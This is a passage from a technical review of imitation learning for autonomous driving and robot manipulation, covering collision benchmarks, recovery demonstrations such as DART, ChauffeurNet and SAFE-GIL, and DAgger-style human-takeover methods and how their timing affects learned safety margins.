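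The 2026 scores come from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). The improvement is large, especially for stationary vehicles, where DiffusionDrive crashes in only 6.8% of runs. Better imitation may not explain all of it. Seyam and colleagues ran both planners' released software unchanged, and that software may include steps that reject dangerous plans. The corrected version of VAD shows how much such steps can raise scores. NeuroNCAP also has no matching scenes without a hazard, so a planner that tends to stop whether or not there is a hazard gains points in the stationary scenes.

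The crossing and head-on scenes are harder to pass by driving slowly, and DiffusionDrive still crashed in 50% and 57% of those runs, respectively. It had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, which matches what Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5. But a planner can detect a vehicle without predicting where it will go, so the late recognition that Jeon and colleagues describe could still contribute. Seyam and colleagues attribute the failures to how rarely such encounters appear in recordings, and fine-tuning on 50 generated scenes roughly halved both planners' collision rates.

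### Would the human have passed?

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed their scenarios so that any model that can't handle all of them should count as unsafe. That is a reasonable standard for a car, but it doesn't measure whether a policy learned what its demonstrators knew, because a perfect copy of a human driver would fail wherever the human fails. Neither Ljungbergh and colleagues nor Seyam and colleagues report results for human drivers, and Li, Javanmardi and colleagues report none for the cut-ins, so the human pass rate has to be estimated.

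A driver who approaches the stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and takes one second to react has three seconds left before impact at that speed, and needs to brake at 2.3 m/s² to stop in time. Nearly every attentive driver would manage that, so the failures of the 2024 networks are good evidence that imitation had not taught them to protect the margin.

The answer is much less certain for crossing vehicles. In the Canadian simulator study that Schumann and colleagues modelled, people often hit a car that turned into their path without stopping. Perhaps many drivers would also fail some of the NeuroNCAP side scenes, so DiffusionDrive's 50% may be closer to human performance than it looks. Head-on encounters require a quick swerve, which most drivers have seldom practised.

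In the hardest case in the cut-in grid, probably no driver could brake in time. With a 5 m gap and a closing speed of 8.3 m/s, the cars are level after 0.6 s, before a typical driver's foot reaches the brake. A driver who holds their speed may get past safely before the other car has finished changing lanes, but that would depend more on timing than on skill. Careful drivers mostly avoid the situation by slowing down earlier, when they notice that the next lane is moving much more slowly.

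The demonstrators could drive the same scenes in a simulator, with the same gaps and warnings as the policy, to find the point at which human responses are no longer enough. The policy's failures would be evidence of poor imitation only if they occurred before that point, because beyond it the scenes are too hard for the demonstrators as well.

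## Training on demonstrations of recovery

Ordinary demonstrations contain few states with a small safety margin, so engineers add them through recovery data, which are demonstrations that start in a bad or unusual state and show the way out. For example, a car might start half a metre off the centre of its lane and steer back. An engineer has to create the bad state and find a person or a program to supply the right action from there. How the engineer does both affects whether a policy learns to keep its distance from danger or only to regain that distance after losing it.

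### Moving the camera and disturbing the expert

The need for such data was already clear with ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in 1989 to steer a vehicle. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, report that ALVINN steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover. To remedy this, Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images so that the vehicle seemed to be elsewhere on the road, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. In 2016, engineers at NVIDIA got a similar effect by adding a camera on each side of the central one.

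Neither method requires anyone to drive badly. If an offset camera shows the road from 0.5 m too far to the right, and the label steers the car back over two seconds, a car travelling at 13 m/s has to point about 1° to the left on average. But these pictures only show the road from a different position or angle in the lane. They can't show a following gap of 12 m if the driver never came closer than 45 m to the car ahead.

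Another option is to disturb the car while the expert drives. In 2018, Codevilla, Müller and others briefly nudged the steering and trained the network on the driver's corrections, not on the nudges.

Laskey and colleagues fit the disturbance to the learner's own mistakes. They first collect some demonstrations without noise, train a policy on them, and measure how its actions differ from the expert's. The noise for the remaining demonstrations then has the covariance

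Σ = c × average of (a_learner − a_expert)(a_learner − a_expert)ᵀ

where c sets the overall strength. If the learner's errors are three times as large in one direction as in another, so is the noise. The expert therefore has to correct the kinds of error that the learner is likely to make.

In the main test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time, and those trained with noise 79%. Doubling c lowered the success rate with noise to 72%, possibly because people found the stronger noise hard to work against.

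The expert stays fairly safe under noise of this kind. On a simulated humanoid, it reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger, which lets the learner act, ran policies that earned over 80% less reward than the expert. But the recordings stay close to the expert's usual path, so they contain few states near failure.

### Altering the recording afterwards

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a driving network trained on about 60 days of human driving. Its developers altered some of the recordings by moving the car's current position by up to 0.5 m in each direction and turning its heading by up to 60°. They then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new position, to the original end. As the training label, they used the part of the curve after the new position, which no human had driven.

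The developers also added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. The collision penalty has little effect on ordinary recordings, because the human drivers in them don't collide and the overlap is zero once the network predicts roughly what the human did. It has more effect on the altered paths, since some of them do run into other vehicles.

They tested each version in 20 variations of each situation.

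| Training | Returned to the lane from an offset start | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | never | about half |
| Altered paths added | 50% | about half |
| Altered paths and penalties | 50% | about half |
| Same, with the imitation loss at half weight | always | about half |
| Same, with the imitation loss switched off in half of the examples | always | 10% |

The version with the imitation loss at half weight returned to its lane every time but still hit the parked car about half the time. Returning to the lane centre doesn't require the network to detect parked cars, so learning to do it did not teach the network to avoid them. The 10% in the last row overstates the remaining weakness, because the car sometimes approached too fast to steer around the parked car.

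In two of 20 approaches to a slower car, however, that last version tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road instead of dropping back. It also predicted ordinary recordings less accurately than the version trained only on recordings, even though that version drove far worse.

### Pushing towards danger

Random noise is as likely to push a car away from a row of parked cars as towards it. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, calculate the most dangerous push instead. They start from the value V introduced earlier, the closest approach to failure that still lies ahead if the system does its best, and add an opponent that can disturb every action. In step-by-step form, this gives

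V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a + d)) }

The system chooses the action a that maximizes V, and the opponent chooses the disturbance d, within a size limit, that minimizes V. During data collection, the computer adds the opponent's d to the expert's action but records the action the expert intended. It draws the size limit at random at every step, which varies the recordings and avoids pushing the expert close to failure every time.

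In a simulation of a wheeled robot steering among obstacles, raising the largest push from 20% to 60% of the steering limit reduced the share of runs in which the policy collided from 19% to 7%. Neither random noise nor DART's fitted noise improved safety in the same task. A learner can make its largest errors in directions where it has plenty of room, so noise fitted to those errors may give it little practice near obstacles.

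Ciftci and colleagues also tested the method on a small quadrotor that a person flew between cylinders with a game controller. A policy cloned from ordinary flights collided in 11 of 20 test flights, and one cloned from disturbed flights collided in none. Half of the test flights used arrangements of cylinders that were not in the training data. The improvement is too large to be chance, although a true collision rate of up to 14% could still produce no collisions in 20 flights.

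The method requires a model of the machine's dynamics and a definition of failure, and it works only if the expert can cope with the pushes. A simplified model was enough for the quadrotor. Failure is harder to define when a cup might slip or a bag of sweets might spill.

### Adding a dangerous vehicle

The pushes described so far all act on the learner's own machine. In traffic, the safety margin often disappears because someone else cuts in or crosses the road, so other researchers create the bad state by adding a vehicle.

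*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) uses reconstructions of real streets from the nuScenes recordings. It picks a point that the recorded car reaches 5 to 15 seconds later and routes another vehicle there at the same moment, so repeating the human's drive would cause a crash. A path-planning program supplies the label, either a swerve that begins about 25 m before the meeting point or a stop that begins about 15 m before it.

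Both distances are fixed, so a faster car has less time. A car covers the 25 m in 3.1 s at 8 m/s and in 1.9 s at 13 m/s. Stopping within 15 m requires a deceleration of at least 2.1 m/s² from 8 m/s and 5.6 m/s² from 13 m/s. A driver who keeps a margin in seconds would start braking earlier at the higher speed, but these labels don't show that.

Theocharous and colleagues trained two planners on 100 such scenes mixed with ordinary driving and tested them on NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop collision test described earlier. The collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, to which the researchers had added nine evasive ones. Adding these paths without further training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the demonstrations. The researchers kept the version with the best closed-loop results,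 which may overstate the improvement if they chose it using the same benchmark.

UniAD, the other planner, barely improved in closed loop, from 66.7% to 65.2%. Yet on recordings of similar critical scenes, the average distance between its plan and the label three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. A planner can therefore match recovery demonstrations closely and still fail to recover when it drives. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that UniAD gained less because it had no ready-made evasive paths to choose from, but they did not test this.

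### Scenes built against one planner

Seyam and colleagues designed their scenes to target the weaknesses of a particular planner. In 95.9% of its collisions, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, and they classified these collisions as planning failures. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the share was still 89.3%. They therefore retrained only the part of the model that plans and left the perception network unchanged.

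To find its weak points, they copied this planner and attached a small network that feeds it vehicle positions instead of camera images. They could then adjust the other vehicle's steering and acceleration, step by step, to bring it onto the path the planner would choose. With images, they would have had to render new video for every adjustment.

The label is the escape route that passes the other vehicle with the most clearance. A search program finds this route while holding the other vehicle's movement fixed. Seyam and colleagues discard the 15% of scenes in which no route clears the other vehicle by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay.

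They then compared several kinds of training scene, using 50 of each. The table gives the planners' collision rates on NeuroNCAP.

| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Planner's own car displaced, no added threat | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Built against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
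| Built against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive starts at 28.0% here but at 52.7% in Theocharous and colleagues' tests. The two setups must differ, so only changes within each study are comparable.

Displacing the planner's own car, as in ChauffeurNet, reduced collisions by only 4.2 and 2.8 percentage points. Learning to correct its own deviations therefore does not make a policy much better at dealing with a vehicle coming towards it.

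DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points after training on scenes built against it, but by only 6.7 points after training on scenes built against SparseDrive. If it had learned a general rule for staying clear of other vehicles, SparseDrive's scenes should have helped more. It may instead have learned responses to particular encounters, or it may already have been able to handle many of SparseDrive's scenes and so had little to learn from them. The gap was much smaller for SparseDrive, whose rate fell by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's.

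The choice of label mattered less than the choice of scenes. On the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 30.8% after training with the maximum-clearance label and 33.1% with a label that was always maximum braking.

### Robot arms that try again

Robot arms can often fail at one step and still finish the task, so their recovery data usually show how to undo a failed attempt and repeat it. Such recoveries are rare in ordinary recordings. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large set of robot demonstrations, and found at least one recovery in only 3.7% of episodes.

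Hu and colleagues let a partly trained policy work until failure seems imminent. A person then takes over, moves the robot's arms back to a position familiar from the original demonstrations, completes the step that was going wrong, and ends the episode. In the more common kind of takeover, the person finishes the step from wherever the arms are. Hu and colleagues argue that moving back is easier to learn, because many earlier positions will do, while only a few final positions count as success.

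They tested this on hanging a shirt, sealing a container lid and packing a takeaway box with two real robot arms. With five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Earlier projects by other groups had reached 75% with 89 hours and about 64% with 116 hours, but on different robots. In the researchers' own laboratory, the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to reach the same performance, and it did better than ordinary takeovers.

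Repeated attempts can raise the success rate without making any single attempt better. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always reset itself, it succeeds 84% of the time with two attempts and 94% with three. In later rounds of training, successful runs contained more recoveries and the success rate was higher, which fits this explanation. But the later policies had also learned from more data, so the correlation doesn't show how much the recoveries contributed.

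Collecting recoveries on a robot is slow because somebody has to set up each failure and reset the equipment. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people stage failures and correct them with their own hands in front of a head-level camera. This produced about 517 usable recoveries per hour, compared with 49 when a person controlled the robot. Human hands move differently from grippers, so the policy uses the human recordings only to learn how large corrections should be and how they unfold over time. It learns the direction and the contact from robot recordings.

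The four tasks were putting a brush in a cup, sweeping a table, placing a disk and stacking cubes. The table gives average success rates over 80 trials from normal starting positions and 80 from staged failures.

| Training data | Normal start | Failure start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| Plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
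| Plus 300 human recoveries, simply mixed in | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Same data, using only the size and timing of human corrections | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The first two rows are unusually clear evidence that successful demonstrations alone did not teach recovery. Adding 300 more successful demonstrations improved the policy's performance from a normal start but not after a failure. The policy later learned to recover from a narrower range of failures than the last row might suggest, because the test failures were of the same general kind as those in training.

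*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one policy for the task and another for recovery. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) first builds a simulated copy of the workstation. It attempts the task there, diagnoses what went wrong and develops a correction, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the work, calls the recovery policy when something goes wrong, and checks that the task can continue. If no known recovery works, a person demonstrates a new one.

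The four real tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them, with 20 trials each. Mean success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after DAgger-style training on successful runs and human demonstrations, and to 87.5% when the recovery policy was available. The second increase, from 62 to 70 successes in 80 trials, could be due to chance, although all four tasks improved. Most of the overall gain came from the task policy failing less often rather than from the recovery policy.

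### Keeping a margin or returning to one

What recovery demonstrations can teach about keeping a margin depends on how much of the margin is left when they begin. Demonstrations with small disturbances teach a policy to correct its deviations before they use up the margin, as in the earlier example of the row of parked cars. A policy keeps a buffer against its own errors by making many small recoveries, which the methods of Laskey, Ciftci and their colleagues can teach. A demonstration that starts with a ring already stuck on a peg can teach a policy to free the ring but not to avoid getting it stuck.

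The margin a policy learns also depends on where the demonstration ends. If a driver whose gap has shrunk to 12 m drops back to 45 m, the full recording shows how to recover and what gap to aim for, but it shows neither if an engineer cuts it once the gap stops shrinking. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by having operators return all the way to familiar positions. A coloured overlay on the camera image shows the operators where the grippers used to be, but not how hard they pressed.

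Ciftci and colleagues report one of the few direct measurements of distance, using a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway guided by a camera. The expert steers towards the centreline, and the aircraft fails if it moves 10 m to either side of that line.

| Largest push, as a share of the steering limit | Left the runway | Typical distance from the centreline on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 3.1 m |
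| 30% | 63% | 3.5 m |
| 50% | 11% | 3.8 m |

The distances are the square roots of the mean squared distances reported in the paper. With the strongest pushes, the aircraft left the runway far less often, but in the runs where it stayed on, it was typically closer to the edge. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the poorer task performance to the training data, which contain more dangerous states and fewer ordinary ones.

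Selection may explain part of the difference. A policy that leaves the runway in two-thirds of its runs may stay on it only after easy starts near the centre, while a better policy also stays on after difficult starts and spends time recovering from them. Selection is a weaker explanation for the first two rows, where the aircraft left the runway almost equally often but the typical distance still grew by 0.4 m. Comparing the policies only on starts after which both stayed on the runway would help.

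Ciftci and colleagues found something similar when they protected an ordinary cloned policy with a safety filter, a program that takes over close to the point of no return. When the filter was given the aircraft's exact position, it kept the aircraft on the runway, but the cloned policy did not steer back to the centreline. Staying on the runway therefore did not show that the policy had regained its margin.

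The driving studies provide less direct evidence. After training on adversarial scenes, DiffusionDrive's average distance from the human's path in ordinary recordings barely changed, going from 0.574 m to 0.580 m. Its usual following distance probably didn't change much either, although the average could hide differences in a few scenes. NeuroNCAP measures collisions and impact speeds, so it can't show whether the planner learned to leave the 4 m of clearance in its training labels.

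For robot arms, the main results of all three recovery studies are success rates, with no figures for clearance, contact force or grip force. Hu and colleagues mention one simulated run that counted as a success even though the policy, trained on full demonstrations, pressed with excessive force until a part went in. A robot that crushed the takeaway box a little while closing it could also be counted as successful.

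A force sensor would show whether a policy grips the wet cup with a margin like a person's. The cup needs at least 6.5 N per finger. A policy that grips with 6 N and tightens to 9 N when the cup slips would finish the task, and so would one that grips with 9 N from the start, but only the second keeps a margin. Telling them apart requires measuring the force before any slip.

### Learning the mistake as well

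A recording of a recovery often includes the mistake that made it necessary. If the training data include the frames in which a car drifts towards the kerb, the policy may learn to drift and then steer back. Each method has its own way of keeping the mistake out of the training data.

| Method | How the bad state arises | Who supplies the action | How training treats the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
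| DART, SAFE-GIL | Noise or a calculated push | Expert | Uses the expert's intended action as the label |
| ChauffeurNet | Altered recording | Fitted curve | Gives altered examples a tenth of the normal weight |
| CriticalScenes | Inserted vehicle | Planning program | Replaces the human's path, which would now crash |
| RaC | Policy's own attempt | Person who takes over | Drops the policy's frames before the takeover |
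| EgoRecovery | Staged failure | Person or robot operator | Starts recording at the failure |
| Recova | Failure in simulation or on the robot | Coding agent or person | Leaves out failed segments |

Reducing the weight, as the ChauffeurNet developers did, limits the problem but does not remove it. They deliberately ran some of the altered paths through other vehicles, so the imitation loss trains the network to copy a collision while the penalty trains it to avoid one. The final version dropped the imitation loss for half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and related losses. This may be why it was the only version that learned to pass the parked car.

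A policy can also apply a recovery when nothing is wrong. Backing away from a half-finished task is sensible after a failed grasp but wasteful after a good one. Ge and colleagues therefore trained part of their network to recognise when a correction is needed. When they let the correction signal act all the time, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%. The network also learned the size of a correction only from frames in which someone was making one. Without that restriction, success from failure starts fell from 85% to 55%.

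Leaving out the mistake makes it harder for a policy to learn to act early. In Hu and colleagues' work, operators take over when failure seems imminent, and by then most of the safety margin has gone. Suppose a cloned driving policy drifts towards a parked car for two seconds before a person grabs the wheel with 10 cm to spare. At ten frames per second, training drops the 20 frames in which a careful driver would already have been steering away, and keeps the last-moment rescue. To learn to act sooner, the policy would also need an expert's action for those 20 frames.

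## DAgger and learning from human takeovers

In DAgger (dataset aggregation), an expert says what to do in every state the learner reaches, so the training data can include expert actions for the seconds before a rescue. Human experts find this labeling hard to do well, so many later methods let them take over the controls instead. The timing of the takeover affects which part of the safety margin the policy can learn.

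### The algorithm and its guarantee

Ross and colleagues set out DAgger in 2011 as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a first policy.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer stores every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The computer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
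5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert's action can replace the policy's with probability β, which shrinks each round. This stops a poor early policy from spending most of its time in states that later versions will never visit.

The guarantee concerns a policy's error in the states it reaches itself. Suppose the policy drives alone in step 2. Let π̂ᵢ be the policy that drives in round i, and ℓᵢ(π) the average loss of any policy π on the states reached in that round. Then

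minᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε + γ

The left-hand inequality holds because the best of N policies is at least as good as their average. On the right, ε is the average loss over all N rounds of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. The regret γ is how much worse the successive policies did than that one, and retraining on all past data drives it towards zero. Combined with the earlier bound for errors in the learner's own states, this means that over T steps the best policy satisfies

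J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + constant

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately.

The proof that regret shrinks applies only when the loss is strongly convex, as it is for regularised linear models but not for deep networks. The error ε is small only if a single policy can match the expert's labels in every state visited, using only what the learner observes. The term u is small only if the expert could still correct the learner's mistakes.

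Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

Their other game, Super Mario Bros., is more relevant to safety margins. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration started from that position. DAgger collected labels for those states, and later policies learned to get free. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario travelled, but not whether these policies also jumped as early as the expert.

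### Two rounds on a motorway

Suppose an expert follows another car at 30 m/s and tries to keep a gap of 45 m. At any other gap g, the expert drives at (g − 45)/15 m/s relative to the car ahead, so at a gap of 30 m they fall back at 1 m/s. The demonstrations contain only gaps of 44 to 46 m, and the cloned policy drives 0.5 m/s too fast at every gap.

In the first round, the policy drives for 30 seconds and the gap shrinks from 45 to 30 m. The expert labels each state along the way with the speed they would drive, which is 0.33 m/s slower than the leader at 40 m and 1 m/s slower at 30 m. After retraining, the policy falls back when the gap is short. If it still drives 0.2 m/s faster than the expert would at each gap, it settles at 42 m, where the expert would drive 0.2 m/s slower than the leader and the policy therefore matches the leader's speed.

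In the second round, another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 12 m. The data contain no gap below 30 m, so suppose the policy holds its speed. The expert labels this situation with a speed 2.2 m/s below the leader's. After retraining, the policy can also restore the gap after a cut-in.

If nobody had cut in, the policy would have stayed near 42 m and the data would still contain no examples below 30 m. DAgger covers only the dangers that arise during data collection, so engineers who want a policy to handle cut-ins have to include cut-ins while collecting data.

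### Letting the human drive

A person in the expert's role would have had to watch the gap shrink for 30 seconds while their commands had no effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this spoils the labels, because people need feedback to control a machine well. A driver who turns the wheel by 5° and sees no effect may turn it to 10°, and the computer records 10° as the correct action. Switching control back and forth between the person and the policy makes the steering seem to lag, which can also make people overcorrect.

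In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until a human supervisor judges that it has left the set of acceptable states. The supervisor then takes control without interruption until the car is back in a safe state, and returns control to the policy. The algorithm adds only the actions recorded during the takeover to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 m apart. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time, while HG-DAgger kept improving. On a real car driving among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They consider the real-car data too limited for firm conclusions, and they advise against using HG-DAgger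 where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

They also recorded how much an ensemble of networks disagreed about the right action at each takeover. They called this disagreement "doubt" and used the recorded values to set a threshold for it. Policies that started above the threshold collided 12 times as often as those that started below it. However, doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, so a policy that learned to tailgate from its demonstrations could follow at 12 m while its doubt stayed below the threshold.

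### What an early or a late takeover records

Suppose a car driven by a policy at 30 m/s approaches a truck travelling at 20 m/s. A supervisor who takes over 60 m behind the truck can brake at 1.7 m/s² and match the truck's speed at a gap of 30 m, a headway of 1.5 s. A supervisor who waits until the gap is 10 m has to brake at 6.3 m/s² to match the truck's speed at a gap of 2 m.

The early recording shows how to restore a comfortable margin, while the late one shows an emergency stop and, if the supervisor hands back control at once, ends at a headway of 0.1 s. The late recording contains no expert action for the five seconds in which the gap fell from 60 to 10 m, so a policy could match it perfectly by approaching every truck at full speed and braking at the last moment.

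Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, prove a general version of this point. A policy trained only on takeovers can imitate the recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. They therefore also use the time when the supervisor did nothing, which they treat as a judgement that the car was doing well enough. Their method learns a score Q for each state s and action a, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores towards three conditions:

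- Q(s, a) ≤ B while the supervisor leaves the car alone
- Q(s, a) > B in the last 15 steps before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the supervisor's action and a′ any other

Spencer and colleagues compared the results on a one-tenth-scale car turning a sharp corner, and they measured its distance from obstacles.

| Driver | Average distance from obstacles | Jerkiness of steering |
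|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.34 m | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.44 m | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 0.40 m | 0.0135 |
| Human | 0.68 m | 0.0114 |

The policies trained with the two takeover methods learned to avoid collisions but kept only about 60% of the human's distance from the walls. This is likely because supervisors tolerate smaller margins than they would keep themselves. Someone who drives 0.68 m from the walls may not bother to intervene at 0.40 m, and the method then treats 0.40 m as acceptable. The evidence comes from a single corner, and the learners could choose only from 64 short paths, so part of the gap may have another cause.

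The absence of a takeover is even more misleading when the supervisor is slow to intervene. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise policies in a simple driving simulator. Some supervisors reacted late, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would correct it. Expert Intervention Learning failed in every run on the simulated highway, probably because it had learned to treat many of the states before a late takeover as good.

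To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size, using a program as the supervisor. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Runs ended early about three times as often after training on long delays as on short ones.

To remedy this, Zhu and colleagues have supervisors rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. If supervisors intervene once the accumulated error exceeds their tolerance, a stretch of driving that made a tolerant supervisor step in must have been worse than one that a stricter supervisor left alone. The researchers train a cost function on such comparisons and use it to steer the policy away from high-cost states, including those where nobody took over. With this method, 34% of highway runs failed, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.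 Part of the gain came from additional unsupervised runs; without them, 50% failed. At a simulated intersection, the failure rate fell only from 45% to 40%.

Taking over too early can also hurt learning. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the takeover time in a simulated task where a robot had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. With the same number of expert actions for training, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. In the immediate takeovers, the expert used many of those actions to open the drawer, which the policy could already do.

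Zhao and colleagues use the expert's first movements to adjust when the system requests help. The system requests help sooner next time if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, and waits longer if the expert does what the policy would have done.

### Warnings before the takeover

Engineers can label the moments before a takeover instead of moving the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) does this with words, in a method called TakeVLA. TakeVLA starts from SimLingo, the CARLA-trained policy from the erased-pedestrian tests, which writes a short explanation before it plans a path. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulation takes over for 2.5 seconds when it would slow down but SimLingo has not done so for half a second, when a collision is less than a second away at constant velocities, or when the car is stuck.

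During the takeover, SimLingo learns to copy the program's actions. For the one second before the takeover, there is no expert action to copy, so SimLingo learns to write a warning that fits what is coming, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Its training ties its driving to its text, so an earlier warning can make the car slow down earlier. A final stage of reinforcement learning penalises collisions and departures from the program's path in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers.

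| Training (first round) | Driving score | Success rate | Average TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover data added | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Explanations rewritten | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Warnings before takeovers added | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning added | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Takeover data alone raised the driving score by 1.43 points and the average time to collision (TTC) by 0.33 s. Adding the warnings raised TTC by another 0.46 s but barely changed the success rate. This would be expected if takeovers mainly train the car to get out of danger, while the moments before them train it to keep its distance. Two further rounds raised the driving score to 89.72, while TTC stayed close to its first-round level.

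### What an average TTC can hide

Gao and colleagues average TTC over the road users within 100 m ahead that the car is closing on, so a few dangerous encounters hardly affect the result. For example, a policy with nine encounters at 9 s and one at 0.5 s averages 8.15 s, while a policy with all ten at 7.2 s averages 7.2 s. The first policy looks safer even though it nearly crashed, and the 0.95 s difference is about as large as the full method's lead over SimLingo in the table.

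Harmless encounters can also inflate the average time-to-collision (TTC). If the policy closes on a car 50 m ahead at 0.5 m/s, the TTC is 100 s. Adding that encounter to 99 others that average 7.2 s raises the average to 8.1 s. Tailgating a car at equal speed doesn't count, because the gap isn't closing and the TTC is undefined.

The increase is still some evidence of gentler approaches, since every version drove the same 220 routes. The simplest alternative explanation, that TakeVLA drives more slowly everywhere, doesn't fit the data, because after three rounds its speed relative to surrounding traffic was almost identical to SimLingo's. The share of encounters below 2 s and the headways would show much more directly whether the policy keeps a larger margin.

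### Waiting until braking is not enough

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, published in August 2026, let the policy get closer to a collision before the expert takes over. They also start from SimLingo and use a program as the expert. When this program predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking, a simulation looks up to two seconds ahead to see whether full braking on the planned path would be enough:

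- If braking would prevent the collision, SimLingo keeps control.
- If not, the program searches for an escape. It shifts the path sideways in steps of 0.2 m, up to 3 m, and inside junctions it also tries continuing at a quarter or half of the current speed.
- If it finds an escape and the collision is less than 1 s away, it takes over. Between 1 and 1.5 s away, it takes over only if the search succeeds in two of four successive frames.
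- If it finds no escape and the collision is less than 1 s away, it brakes as hard as it can.

In a separate set of runs, SimLingo is allowed to crash or break a traffic rule. The program then labels each frame from the preceding two seconds with the path and speed it would have chosen, much as in the original DAgger. It discards frames in which the other road user was outside SimLingo's view. In simulation, the program's plans avoided the collision in 95% of frames from 1.6 to 2 s before impact, but in only 58% of those from the last 0.4 s.

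With the same underlying language model, training on these data raised SimLingo's driving score on the Bench2Drive benchmark from 86.0 to 90.1 and its success rate from 65% to 73%. The driving score on much longer routes was 45, compared with 22 for the original SimLingo, and the success rate on unfamiliar scenarios was 63%, compared with 55%. Leaving out the labelled frames from before takeovers lowered the Bench2Drive success rate by 5.6 points. Leaving out the runs with the new trigger lowered it by 7.7 points, and most of that difference remained when Zhong and colleagues matched the amount of data.

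Zhong and colleagues then compared the trigger's timing with that of three others. They recorded when each would first have fired in 276 episodes that ended in a collision and 699 that didn't, without letting any of them intervene before a collision. The medians in the table cover only cases where a trigger first fired during the last two seconds.

| Trigger | First fired in last 2 s | Fired earlier | Never fired | Median time to collision | Fired without a collision |
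|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from expert's | 39 | 235 | 2 | 1.62 s | 618 |
| Policy fails to slow with expert | 14 | 259 | 3 | 1.45 s | 660 |
| Collision within 1 s at constant velocity | 138 | 133 | 5 | 0.95 s | 416 |
| RoG-DAgger | 180 | 40 | 56 | 0.72 s | 204 |

The later trigger interrupts the policy less often and lets it reach more of the critical states that are missing from its original training data. A version that used TakeVLA's triggers and expert without its reinforcement learning collected about three times as much data but reached a driving score of only 87.6. Giving that version RoG-DAgger's expert didn't improve it, which suggests that the trigger's timing matters.

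There is little time to delay a takeover, however. When Zhong and colleagues delayed takeovers by 0.3 s, collisions with the vehicle that had set off the trigger rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier gave no clear improvement. The trigger also missed 56 of the 276 collisions, many of them sideways contacts with objects such as open car doors.

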